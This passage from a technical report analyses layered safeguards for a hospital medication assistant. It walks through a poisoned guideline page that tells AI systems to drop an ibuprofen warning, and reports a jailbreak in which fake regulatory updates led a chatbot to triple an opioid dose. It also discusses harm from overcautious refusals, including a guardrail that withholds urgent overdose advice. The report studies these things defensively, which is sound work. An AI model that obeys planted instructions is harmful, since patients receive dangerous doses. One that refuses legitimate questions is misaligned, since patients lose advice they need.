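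Some systems also start the main model before the input checks have finished, which is the default in OpenAI's software for building agents. OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools by the time a check flags the input. For the medication assistant, an early start would be acceptable while the model is only drafting text that the software can discard, but not if the model could send a message to a pharmacy.

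Streaming creates a similar problem. Many chatbots show an answer word by word as the model writes it, and Azure's filter stops the stream when it detects a problem. By then, the patient may have read a dangerous dose. A clinical system should hold the whole answer until the output checks have finished.

In a system with several agents, the position of a check also matters. In OpenAI's software, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer, so an agent in the middle could call a tool without triggering either. OpenAI recommends putting a separate check next to any tool that has an effect outside the conversation.

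Few sources measure how long each layer takes. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) found that isolating an agent from the rest of the computer at a healthcare technology company added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model itself took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. CareGuardAI's chain of language models takes about 13.8 seconds per question. On these figures, isolation and signed tool calls are fast enough to use on every request, while a hospital may want to reserve extra language-model checks for riskier requests.

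### Stricter checks for riskier requests

*Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system that reserves its full audit for high-stakes clinical questions and sends non-clinical ones to a general chat agent. A hospital could use more levels of checking.

| Request | Access and checks | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| General information, such as what methotrexate treats | Guideline library only, with a query check and basic output rules | Staff read a sample afterwards |
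| Personal advice, such as whether she can take ibuprofen | Her record, every output check and an independent drug database | A nurse reviews any answer that a check has flagged |
| Renewing an existing prescription | All of the above, a list of permitted drugs and a stronger identity check | A clinician approves each one, at least at first |
| A new prescription or a changed dose | The assistant can only draft a note | A clinician makes the decision |

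The sorting is the weak point because an attacker would want a risky request to look like general information, and an honest patient may also word a personal question in general terms. The software should therefore set the level from both the question and what the system does. If the model opens the patient's record or names a dose, the request should move up a level, and no later step should be able to move it back down.

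A pilot in Utah relaxes human review in stages. The pilot uses an AI system from Doctronic, a US health technology company, that can renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system can't issue new prescriptions, change treatment or handle controlled drugs. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request.

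Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. The system covers 191 common drugs and no injections. Fortune (2026) adds that a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each medication category before the system can process that category independently.

Even if those 250 reviews found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The reviews also involve mostly ordinary patients, so they provide little evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker.

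In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations, and either the first or a second physician found 97% of them appropriate. The remaining 3% amounts to about 2% of all requests. If the second phase had the same rate and nine in ten cases went unreviewed, about 19 of every 1,000 requests would end in an unreviewed renewal that neither physician would have supported.

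That estimate is rough because the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the review. The possible harm may also be modest. In its analyses, the company rated disagreements between its system and its clinicians from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and Utah's regulator had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months.

### A poisoned guideline passage

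The hospital's guideline library copies updates from an outside publisher. An attacker edits one of the publisher's pages, inserting a false statement that people on methotrexate can use ibuprofen freely and an instruction for AI systems to omit any warning about the combination. The library copies the altered page overnight. The next morning, a patient on methotrexate asks the medication assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee.

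With every layer working, the request travels as follows:

1. The login gives the session access to her own record and the guideline library.
2. The query check finds nothing hostile in her question and classes it as personal advice, so every output check will apply.
3. Retrieval returns her medication list and the altered passage. The passage's source record shows that it came from the publisher's feed and that no pharmacist has reviewed it.
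4. The cleaner detects the line addressed to AI systems. Deleting only that line would leave the false claim in place, so the software withholds the whole passage. It substitutes the last version that a pharmacist approved and alerts the library's editor.
5. The model reads the approved version and drafts an answer telling her not to take ibuprofen unless the team that prescribes her methotrexate agrees.
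6. The interaction rule and the claim check find no problem with the draft.
7. The answer involves no action beyond a message to the patient, which the assistant is allowed to send.
8. No check has raised a concern about the draft, so it goes to her without a nurse's approval.
9. The log records the answer, the withheld passage and the version that replaced it.

Now suppose the cleaner misses the passage because the attacker has written it as ordinary medical guidance, with no command to software. The model receives the passage labelled as outside information but still uses it to generate a reply telling her that she can take 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day.

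The claim check compares this advice with the retrieved passage and approves it because the two agree. The interaction rule uses a different supplier's drug database, which the attacker hasn't altered. The rule finds ibuprofen in the draft and methotrexate on her medication list, so it blocks the answer.

The software tells the patient that a nurse will reply and that she shouldn't take ibuprofen in the meantime. It doesn't send the draft back to the model for a rewrite, because the model would read the same passage again. The nurse sees the draft, the rule it broke, and the passage, which nobody at the hospital has reviewed. She writes the correct answer and reports the page.

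The editor removes the page and searches the log for its identifier to find every earlier answer that relied on it. Staff can then contact the patients who received those answers. Without the identifier, they would have to read every recent answer about ibuprofen.

The interaction rule would have missed the danger if another hospital had prescribed the methotrexate and it wasn't on her list. The software could also use the source record to catch it, by requiring a nurse's approval for any drug advice that rests only on a page nobody has reviewed. A stricter hospital could keep unreviewed pages out of the library, but genuine safety updates would then take longer to reach patients.

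Lee and colleagues used fabricated guidelines, among other materials, to make models recommend unsafe treatment. Mindgard, a security firm, also used false official guidance against a commercial product, giving Doctronic's public chatbot fake regulatory updates, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). The chatbot then tripled the standard dose of OxyContin, a strong opioid. Mindgard entered the updates during a conversation, so the attack didn't alter a shared library. The test didn't cover the separate system that Doctronic runs in Utah.

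Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Axios that the company excludes controlled drugs from all its programmes, whatever appears in a conversation or a generated note. This kind of action limit works even if every earlier check misses the attack, but it protects against false advice only for the drugs on the excluded list.

### Nine agents at a healthcare technology company

*Caging the Agents* is a rare account of layered defences in a working healthcare business. Its author, Saikat Maiti, is vice-president of trust at the health technology company Commure and founder of nFactor Technologies. He reports his own results for nine AI agents at a company whose subsidiaries serve major hospital networks. The agents can run commands, read and write files, query databases and send messages. The types of agent he describes work on research and development, operations and security.

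| Layer | How it works | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A sandbox intercepts the agent's requests to the operating system | Damage from a malicious command |
| Credential proxy | A separate program holds the passwords and keys and adds them to the agent's requests | Theft of passwords and keys |
| Network limits | The agent can contact only the addresses on its list | Sending data to an attacker |
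| Prompt integrity | The software attaches verified sender details to each message, labels outside text as untrusted and adds five rules against injection | Impersonation and prompt injection |

The first three layers work even if an agent follows a planted instruction. Maiti considers prompt integrity the most brittle layer because it relies on the model to follow the labels and rules.

The other layers also have gaps. An attacker who controls an agent can't read its keys but can still send requests through the credential proxy. The operations agents' list of permitted addresses includes the messaging services Slack and Telegram, but it doesn't distinguish messages to colleagues from messages to strangers on the same service. Patient data could therefore leave through either service unless another control checks the recipient.

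On 11 March 2026, an AI agent that audits the fleet reported four high-severity findings on three machines. One machine had 12 access keys in a startup file, and any program on it could read its main configuration file, which held credentials. A second machine had a similarly exposed configuration file, and a third had an exposed key for Amazon's cloud service. Automated procedures fixed all four problems the same day, although some medium-severity ones remained open. The other six machines had nothing above low severity.

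The audit agent is itself a risk, because it can log in to all nine machines. Maiti limits its permissions and records its actions in logs that it can't change or delete.

The audit caught serious configuration mistakes, but the paper does not compare attack success rates with and without the four layers, so its findings do not show how well the layers resist an attack.

The paper also leaves unclear how much of the design was in use. The abstract describes a 90-day deployment of the four-layer architecture, but the dates in the paper run only from 3 February to 11 March 2026, about five weeks. The body calls the complete four-layer version a "migration target". The most recent machines had firewalls, network logging and some prompt rules, but they lacked the credential proxy, the sandbox and the separate network list for each agent.

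The paper's claims about coverage conflict too. Maiti compares the design with eleven case studies from an earlier experiment, in which researchers tried to manipulate similar agents. He claims to cover all eleven attack patterns in the abstract, but only nine in the conclusion. His table shows a direct defence for eight and a partial one for a ninth. Of the other two, one is a problem with the model provider that falls outside the design, and one is helpful behaviour that needs no defence.

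None of the four layers checks clinical advice. An agent could stay in its sandbox, use only permitted addresses and still tell a patient to take methotrexate every day. In the reference design, Maiti's layers would strengthen access control, the labelling of outside text and the limits on actions, but the hospital would still have to supply the output checks in step 6.

### Products with both kinds of safeguard

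Searches in early October 2026 found no published hospital documentation of input defences and output guardrails working together in a live clinical system. The mental-health company Woebot has described both in a trial product. According to *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, one model checked whether each message was on topic and redirected those that weren't, including commands to forget earlier instructions. Other guardrails checked the generated answers before users saw them.

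The closest match among commercial products is Microsoft's healthcare agent service, which hospitals can use to build chatbots. Microsoft made it generally available in Copilot Studio in October 2025 (hadasb, 2025). A classifier checks inputs for jailbreaks, and other filters check them for harmful content (Microsoft, *Abuse Monitoring*). For outputs, Microsoft's *Built-in Health Safeguards* describes checks that the evidence supports the answer and that any clinical codes are genuine.

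This arrangement leaves important work to the hospital. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* makes customers responsible for harm from users who try to bypass the safety system and tells them to use only trusted documents. It also warns that websites may contain injected prompts. Azure offers a separate detector for instructions hidden in documents, but it works only if the developer marks where each document begins and ends. The evidence check might approve advice from the poisoned guideline, because the false passage would be in the library and would support the answer.

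The service blocks a user who sends several problematic messages in a short time, until staff restore access. Its required filters include one for self-harm, so a patient in crisis might lose access when she needs help. A hospital should test the blocking before launch and make sure a blocked patient still sees a crisis line. It should also test what happens when the Azure filter is unavailable, because the service relies partly on that filter.

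Hospitals can set the service to delete conversation logs after one to 180 days. A short period protects privacy, but it could prevent hospitals from finding the patients who received advice from a poisoned page. One solution is to keep a smaller record for longer, with only the patient's identifier, the passages used for each answer and the software versions.

Microsoft advises against using these features with identifiable patient information, and does not intend the service as a medical device or a substitute for professional advice. The medication assistant reads patients' records and advises them on drugs, so it would fall outside those limits. Vienna's main public hospital, AKH Wien, has used the service in a project that collects information from patients before an anaesthetic and drafts clinical notes, and a physician reviews the results.

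## How much protection does another layer add?

A second check helps only with attacks that the first one misses, so its value depends on how much their misses overlap. The second check also adds false alarms. Studies of clinical AI rarely measure the overlap, but readers can often calculate limits on it from the published counts.

### The arithmetic of two filters

Suppose one layer misses a share *m*<sub>1</sub> of attacks and another misses *m*<sub>2</sub>. If they fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, the share that both miss is *m*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>2</sub>. If they don't, that share can be as high as the smaller of the two rates. At that maximum, the weaker layer adds no protection because it misses every attack the stronger one misses.

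The more layers there are, the more it matters whether they miss the same attacks. Five layers that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 0.03% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they all miss the same attacks. False alarms also accumulate. Five layers that each wrongly block 2% of legitimate questions would together block 9.6% if their false alarms are independent, and 10% if no two layers block the same question.

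MEDHARM, a benchmark of 1,100 harmful medical queries, provides real counts for estimating how much protection a second filter adds. Li and colleagues tested the filters one at a time, so the combined effect of any two can only be given as a range.

| Blocking rule | Harmful queries blocked (of 1,100) | Legitimate queries blocked (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard alone | 1,085 | 74 |
| OpenAI's filter alone | 506 | 2 |
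| Block if either filter objects | 1,085 to 1,100 | 74 to 76 |
| Block only if both object | 491 to 506 | 0 to 2 |

Of 1,100 harmful queries, Llama Guard missed 15 and OpenAI's filter missed 594. If their misses were independent, about 8 queries would get past both filters (15 × 594 ÷ 1,100), but the true number could be anything from 0 to 15. Using both filters would raise the false-positive rate from 7.4% to at most 7.6%.

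The protection a filter adds depends on what the hospital already has. Adding Llama Guard to OpenAI's filter would stop at least 579 more of the harmful queries, while adding OpenAI's filter to Llama Guard would stop at most 15 more.

Blocking a query only when both filters flag it almost eliminates false alarms, but it lets through more than half of the harmful queries. A hospital could instead block a query if both filters flag it and send it for a slower check if only one does. Between 72 and 76 of the 1,000 legitimate queries would then get the slower check, and at most 2 would be blocked.

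### Rare attacks and repeated attempts

Suppose that one query in 10,000 is harmful. If the software blocks every query that either filter flags, it stops nearly all the harmful ones but also blocks about 760 legitimate queries for each harmful one. If it sends flagged queries to a nurse instead, a service that receives 1,000 queries a day would send the nurse about 76 of them. At four minutes each, the reviews would take about five hours a day, and the nurse would see a harmful query about once every ten days.

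Llama Guard leaves only 15 harmful queries for OpenAI's filter to catch. Llama Guard alone blocks about 750 legitimate queries for each harmful one it stops. OpenAI's filter blocks only 2 legitimate queries in 1,000, but even if it caught all 15 remaining harmful queries, it could block up to 1,470 more legitimate queries for each one. At this frequency of attacks, the filters would need a combined false-positive rate of about 0.1% to keep the total to ten false blocks per attack.

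A persistent attacker also reduces the benefit, as shown by the earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Given Llama Guard's misses, *p* is about 1.4%, and adding an independent OpenAI filter would cut it to about 0.7%.

| Attempts | Chance of getting past Llama Guard | Chance of getting past both filters, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 7% |
| 50 | 50% | 31% |
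| 100 | 75% | 52% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 98% |

The second filter nearly halves *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so an attacker needs only about twice as many attempts. Limiting the number of attempts can give more protection than adding a second filter. An attacker has a 13% chance of success with ten attempts against Llama Guard alone, and a 52% chance with 100 attempts against both filters.

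The formula assumes that each attempt is a new query drawn at random from a set like MEDHARM. Resending a blocked query would achieve nothing if the filter always gives the same result for the same text, but an attacker who adapts could succeed more often than the table suggests. A query that gets past the filters may still not produce a harmful answer, because the model may refuse it.

### Overlap with the model's own refusals

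The model's safety training is also a layer, and MEDHARM shows how much it overlaps with a filter. Li and colleagues measured how often five models gave unsafe content, with and without OpenAI's filter. The filter let through 54% of the harmful queries. If it were equally likely to block queries that a model would answer safely and queries that it would answer unsafely, the unsafe rate should drop to 54% of its original value.

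| Model | Unsafe answers, no filter | Expected with filter if independent | Measured with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Med-V1-L3B | 11.0% | 5.9% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 11.2% | 18.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9% | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 33.4% | 34.0% |

The two least safe models got nearly all of the expected benefit. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got less than a quarter of it, because the filter mostly blocked queries that the model would have handled safely anyway. The gap between 18.5% and 11.2% is about 80 queries, too many to explain by a few scoring errors. A hospital with a fairly safe model should therefore expect an extra filter to help less than the filter's catch rate suggests.

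### MPIB's test of combined defences

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested combinations of defences against prompt injection in medicine. Its benchmark contains 9,697 cases that LLMs adapted from medical exam questions and questions about research papers. Most are harmless or borderline, and only 1,226 are attacks. Of these, 644 use direct injection and 582 use indirect injection through a retrieved document, such as a false guideline update.

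The team ran 13 open models, both general and medical, with five defence settings.

| Setting | Defence |
|---|---|
| D0 | None added |
| D1 | A system prompt that ranks the standing instructions above retrieved text |
| D2 | An input guard: a small LLM rewrites the user's message to remove hostile commands but keep the clinical question |
| D3 | A context sanitiser: a small LLM neutralises instructions in retrieved documents |
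| D4 | D2 and D3 combined, with D2's verdict controlling how strictly D3 cleans |

A judge model scored each answer's potential harm from 0 (safe) to 4 (catastrophic). MPIB's attack success rate (ASR) counts scores of 2 or more, which includes answers that could mislead a patient. The Clinical Harm Event Rate (CHER) counts only scores of 3 or more, for serious harm. MPIB also measures false refusals, the share of harmless questions that the system wrongly declines. These results show how much the effect of a defence varied between models:

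| Model | Direct CHER: D0 | Direct CHER: D2 | Direct CHER: D4 | Indirect CHER: D0 | Indirect CHER: D4 | False refusals: D0 | False refusals: D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 65.7% | 50.7% | 56.7% | 7.8% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.1% | 80.6% | 20.3% | 23.4% | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 71.6% | 56.7% | 53.7% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Meditron-70B | 94.0% | 89.6% | 98.5% | 53.1% | 37.5% | 16.0% | 33.6% |

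The input guard lowered direct CHER for all 13 models. The combined setting did worse than the input guard alone for 10 of them, and worse than no defence for three: Llama-3.1-8B, MedGemma-4B and Meditron-70B. Against indirect injection, the combined setting had the lowest CHER for three models and tied for the lowest for two more.

D4 and D2 differ on direct attacks, which is odd because D3 has no retrieved documents to clean in those cases. D4 probably also includes D1's system prompt, although the paper doesn't list it. Meditron-70B's false refusal rates support this, since they were 33.3% with D1 and 33.6% with D4, but only 17.0% with D2 and 16.0% with D3. The three models that did worse with D4 than with no defence also did worse with D1. If this is right, a badly suited system prompt caused much of the damage, and a hospital could remove it and keep the other two defences.

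On Meditron-70B, D4 cut indirect CHER by 15.6 percentage points but raised the false refusal rate by 17.6 points. If one question in 10,000 led the system to retrieve a poisoned document, D4 would cause about 11,000 extra false refusals for each seriously harmful answer it prevented.

ASR and CHER can also move in opposite directions. With the input guard, Qwen-2.5-72B's ASR under indirect injection rose from 53.1% to 59.4%, while its CHER fell from 7.8% to 4.7%. More answers were at least misleading, but fewer were seriously harmful. A hospital that looked only at ASR would conclude the guard had made things worse.

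Direct injection appears far more dangerous than indirect injection in these results, but the two sets of cases involve different clinical tasks. Of the 644 direct attacks, 600 concern emergency triage, where a wrong answer can easily be serious, while 548 of the 582 indirect attacks concern guidelines and research evidence. The difference in CHER may therefore come from the task as much as from the injection route.

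MPIB also assumes that the system has already retrieved the poisoned document, so it can't measure the benefit of keeping such documents out of the library. All four defences act before the model answers, so MPIB can't show how many of these harmful answers an output guardrail, such as a contraindication rule or a second judge, would have stopped.

### How reliable are MPIB's figures?

The published rates come from a held-out tenth of the benchmark, with 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks for each model and setting. Llama-3.1-8B appears to do worse under D4, going from 76.1% to 80.6%, but that is a difference of three cases. Qwen-2.5-72B's improvement with the input guard is larger, from 44 cases to 34, but it would fall just short of statistical significance if the two settings were treated as independent samples. Both settings used the same 67 cases, so a paired analysis might give a clearer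 answer. All 13 models improved with the input guard, which is better evidence that it helped.

The judge is a bigger problem. Lee, Jang and Choi used Qwen-2.5-72B as the judge, which is also one of the models they tested. Only 72.8% of its verdicts on the 8,515 answers to attacks were in a usable format, and they counted the rest as serious harm. This is cautious for a safety test, but it means CHER partly measures how often the judge failed to produce a usable score.

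The paper reports CHER in several ways, and together the figures reveal how many verdicts were unusable for each undefended model under direct injection:

| Model | Judged seriously harmful | Judged less harmful or safe | No usable verdict | Published CHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 34 | 23 | 10 | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 16 | 26 | 76.1% |
| Meditron-70B | 10 | 4 | 53 | 94.0% |

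Meditron-70B's 94.0% is based on only 14 usable verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B has 26 unusable verdicts, so a three-case difference between settings is meaningless on its own. The fall in Meditron-70B's indirect CHER is better supported, because at least 29 of its 34 harm events without a defence came from usable verdicts, and the total with D4 was only 24.

The three judges disagreed sharply about how much harm there was. Counting only usable verdicts, the main judge found serious harm in 59.7% of Qwen-2.5-72B's undefended answers to direct attacks, while the other two judges, a smaller Qwen model and Mixtral-8x7B, found none. For Llama-3.1-8B, the three judges gave 61.0%, 11.9% and 0%. There was no model among the 13 for which all three judges agreed on the best defence against direct injection.

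Some checks were more reassuring. When Llama-3.1-70B acted as the judge, it ranked the models in much the same order as the main judge did. Two physicians who scored 300 answers agreed with each other 97.3% of the time on whether an answer was seriously harmful. Their agreement shows that physicians can apply the scale consistently, but it doesn't show whether the judge applies it correctly.

The strongest evidence that a defence can backfire comes from an analysis of 56 cases in which a defence made the outcome worse for Llama-3.1-8B. The analysis excluded unusable verdicts. In 14 cases, the model answered safely without a defence but harmfully with the input guard, because the rewriting had removed the patient's clinical details and left the hostile instruction. In the other 42, a defence made the model refuse a harmless or borderline question.

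A later revision adds three newer models, tested in July 2026. The input guard again lowered direct CHER, from 62.7% to 50.7% for GPT-5.5 and from 70.1% to 50.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither model gave any seriously harmful answers under indirect injection, but both refused about 80% of those cases, so part of their safety came from not answering. Lee, Jang and Choi describe D2 to D4 as diagnostic tools rather than production safeguards, so a commercial guard might do better.

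### Adding and removing single layers

In *CARES*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a jailbreak detector combined with a reminder. Their benchmark has more than 18,000 medical prompts at four levels of harm, including harmless ones. Some prompts are direct, and others disguise the request through vague wording, substituted words or role play. The team trained a small model to recognise the type of disguise, then used its output to warn the main model about the disguise.

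The addition substantially helped Claude 3.5 Haiku and two small Llama models, but helped GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 only slightly. This fits the pattern in MEDHARM, where the less safe models gained more from a filter.

CARES also penalises overblocking. Its Safety Score gives a harmless prompt full marks only if the model answers it, and a severely harmful prompt full marks only if the model refuses. The penalty is limited, because a model that refuses everything still scores 75% if a quarter of the prompts are harmless. Chen and colleagues trained and tested the detector on the same three kinds of disguise, so the results are weak evidence of how well it detects new ones. They also always used the detector and the reminder together, so a hospital can't tell whether the same caution on every prompt would have worked as well.

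*PromptGuard* includes an output check as well as input defences. Alzahrani (2026), in *PromptGuard a structured framework for injection resilient language models*, describes four layers:

1. A filter combines fixed text patterns with a small classifier to block suspicious messages.
2. Formatting marks which text comes from the system and which from the user.
3. A second LLM, the critic, checks whether the answer follows the system's instructions.
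4. A rewriting step softens wording that could be unsafe.

The tests, published in *Scientific Reports*, used general rather than clinical data. The full system cut the attack success rate from 28.1% to 4.5%. That is an 84% reduction, but the paper's headline figure is 67%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The success rate was higher, at 14.3%, when attackers spread the attack over several turns.

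If the layers failed independently, together they should have stopped many more attacks. In separate tests, the filter missed at most 10% of attacks, formatting left at most 62% of successful attacks still working, and the critic missed at most 18%. Multiplying these by the original 28.1% gives about 0.3%, far below the 4.5% that Alzahrani measured. The gap could exist because the layers miss some of the same attacks, or because the final test used harder attacks, since each layer's figures come from different data.

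The critic was most useful against indirect suggestions, which contain no obvious command. On these attacks, precision, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, was 0.64 for the filter and 0.88 for the critic. On direct injection the two were almost equal, at 0.92 and 0.93. This suggests an output check complements an input filter. However, precision doesn't measure how many attacks a layer misses, and because the two were tested separately, the results don't show how many of the attacks that get past the filter the critic would catch.

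Alzahrani reports that the rewriting step didn't directly reduce attack success. The step could also be harmful in medicine, because it treats "must" and "avoid" as signs of an unsafe tone and replaces them with gentler wording. A patient on methotrexate could read a softened warning against ibuprofen as optional advice.

None of these studies switches an input defence and an output guardrail on and off separately to measure their effects on clinical attacks. CareGuardAI comes closest among clinical systems, but its results from removing individual parts conflict, and it didn't test prompt injection. A direct test would need four versions of the same system: no added layers, the input defence alone, the output guardrail alone, and both. Suppose serious harm followed 40% of attacks with neither layer, 20% with only the input defence and 10% with only the output guardrail. If the layers worked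 independently, using both would reduce the rate to 5%. A rate near 10% would mean the input defence added almost no protection once the guardrail was in place.

### The harm from withheld advice

A patient can come to harm if her question is blocked and she doesn't get advice, although a blocked question is often treated as a safe outcome. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measured the harm from missing advice in 100 cases based on real requests from primary-care doctors to specialists at Stanford. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for both the harm of taking a wrong action and the harm of leaving out a right one.

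Wu and colleagues tested 20 LLMs and four clinical AI tools without attacking them. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The researchers also calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, which was worse than any of the systems.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the harm false blocks could cause. If the 760 legitimate questions blocked for each attack were like the NOHARM cases, and nobody else answered them, blocking would add about 90 to 260 cases with potential for severe harm. The lower figure assumes that the blocked model was the worst of those tested, and the higher figure assumes that it was the best.

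The real number for the medication assistant would almost certainly be much lower, because most of its questions are simpler than a specialist referral and a blocked patient can phone a pharmacist. The scoring was also strict, often counting an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up.

*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar imbalance in six models, each of which had a higher average score for harm from withheld advice than for harm from bad advice. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 1.13 for withheld advice and 0.09 for bad advice. The main scores came from Claude Opus, which was also one of the models tested and had the lowest score for withheld advice, so its ranking deserves some caution.

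Another layer can also restore missing advice. Wu and colleagues had models review or combine each other's answers, and teams of models from different companies did better than teams of models from a single company. The researchers suggest that models from different companies make partly different errors, which a reviewer can catch. But some teams did worse than the best single model, and the improvement depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer.

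Human review has a similar limit. In a randomised study of 101 US physicians, also part of NOHARM, access to GPT-5.4 improved their treatment plans, but they left out many of its appropriate suggestions. If they had included everything it proposed, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4's advice alone. These physicians were writing plans rather than approving drafts, so the result applies only indirectly to the nurse who checks the medication assistant's messages. It still suggests showing her what a draft may have left out, as well as what may be wrong with it.

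## How do layers interfere with each other or fail together?

One layer can interfere with another, for example by deleting a symptom that the model needed. Several layers can also fail from the same cause, which is called common-mode failure, as when a forged guideline misleads both the model and the software that checks its answer. Removing a layer that interferes improves the results, but removing one of two layers that share a weakness makes no difference to attacks that exploit it, because both layers miss them.

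### Layers that damage each other's work

Any layer that edits text can remove clinical facts along with the attack. Suppose a patient tells the medication assistant that she takes methotrexate, has a sore mouth and a fever, and wants an answer with no warnings. The input guard should cut only the demand for no warnings. If it shortens the message to a question about sore mouths, the model does not receive the fever or the methotrexate, which together can signal a dangerous fall in white blood cells.

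MPIB, the prompt-injection benchmark, includes 14 cases in which rewriting removed clinical details and left the hostile instruction. In its indirect attacks, the user's message is innocent, so the input guard has nothing hostile to remove. Yet in the results published by Lee, Jang and Choi, the guard raised the success rate of these attacks for all 13 models, by one to five cases out of 64. The same guard handled the same 64 questions each time, so a few bad rewrites could explain all 13 increases, which makes them weaker evidence than 13 separate results would be. Seriously harmful answers became more common for only four models and less common for six.

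The software can reduce this damage by checking, as PARSE does, that each fact is still there after the rewrite. Each drug, dose and symptom also needs a label showing its source, so that an attacker's false dose isn't mistaken for a confirmed one.

Rewriting can also destroy evidence that a later check would use. Suppose a clinic sends a letter about a different patient with the same name. The date of birth in the header would reveal the mistake, but a cleaner that paraphrases the letter may drop the header before the identity check runs. Similarly, once a cleaner has deleted a planted command, the rest of a forged letter may look ordinary to the judge model. Both risks are inferred from the order of the steps, not measured. The hospital can keep the original, check identity and source before cleaning, and pass on a note of every deletion. Fixed rules should do the early checks, because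 a language model reading the original could follow a planted command.

A refusal can do more harm than the answer it replaces. Suppose a patient writes that she has taken her weekly methotrexate dose every day for five days. The model correctly drafts a message telling her to go to an emergency department now, but an output guardrail that blocks any discussion of overdoses replaces the message with a statement that the assistant can't help. The strictest filters tested on MEDHARM could have the same effect, although the test didn't measure how often a refusal replaced urgent advice.

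The remedy is to run an emergency check first and let it add a short instruction that later layers cannot delete, such as the number to call. The emergency check can also fail, as ChatGPT Health's crisis banner did when a message also contained normal blood results.

An early "safe" label can also weaken later checks. In MPIB's combined defence, the input guard labels the user's message, and that label determines how strictly the sanitiser cleans the retrieved documents. If a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen, the guard correctly labels her question "safe". The sanitiser then cleans the documents only lightly, even if a retrieved guideline passage contains an attack.

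Against indirect attacks, the combined defence led to a higher rate of seriously harmful answers than the sanitiser alone for four of the 13 models, and a lower rate for seven. For Meditron-7B, the rate rose from 43.8% to 51.6%. Lee, Jang and Choi don't report the labels, and the combination probably included an extra system prompt, so the label may not have caused the increases. A safer design lets an early label make later checks stricter but never more lenient. That requires cleaning every document thoroughly, which takes longer and removes more legitimate text.

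### One cause that defeats several layers

Developers often build a guard and a clinical assistant from the same open model, which can make both fail together. If that model never learned that the antibiotic trimethoprim is dangerous with methotrexate, the assistant may recommend taking them together and the guard may approve. Clusmann and colleagues found a related weakness when they tested four models on cancer images. A second copy of each model, told to look for malicious content, failed to protect three of the four. Each copy had the same training as the model it guarded and saw the same image containing the attack, so the test can't show which was responsible. A guard from a different model family should help, though how much depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

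Clinical wording can get a false instruction past several layers at once. For example, a forged specialist's letter tells the patient to take methotrexate daily. The injection detector passes it because it sounds professional, and the model accepts it for the same reason. Omar and colleagues found that models accepted false advice far more often in discharge notes than in Reddit posts, although the claims differed between the two. A clinician may not notice anything odd in the style either. Two physicians gave 100 passages generated for MPIB an average of 4.19 out of 5 for clinical plausibility. The hospital can store the letter's source separately and require confirmation before any unreviewed letter changes a dose, but this doesn't help if the attacker sends the letter from a real specialist's stolen account.

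Layers that rely on the same source can fail together. If the model and the claim check both use the hospital's guideline library, one false page can cause errors in both. A separate drug database helps, but its supplier may copy from the same published papers as the guideline publisher, so the hospital should ask both companies where they get their facts.

A judge model that reads a patient's outside letters may follow an instruction planted in them to approve the clinical AI's answer. A fixed rule that receives only drug codes and doses can't follow such instructions, but it covers only the dangers that someone has written into it. It remains unclear how often planted text misleads a clinical judge model, so the case for fixed rules rests mainly on how they work.

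**Harm spread over several turns.** Checking each answer separately can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. For example, an assistant might approve a cold remedy containing paracetamol in the morning, paracetamol for a headache at noon, and a prescription painkiller that also contains it in the evening. Each answer stays within the daily limit, but the total exceeds it. An attacker can exploit the same gap, and PromptGuard stopped fewer attacks when attackers spread them over several turns. The assistant should check the whole conversation and keep a running total of doses that doesn't reset when a new chat starts. However, with a longer history, an instruction planted early on remains in the text the judge checks.

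Defences tuned to known attacks generally become weaker against an adaptive attacker.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Engineers tried a similar remedy long before LLMs by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment that ran 27 such programs through a million tests each. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A 1985 theoretical paper had already proposed that even programs with different designs fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others.

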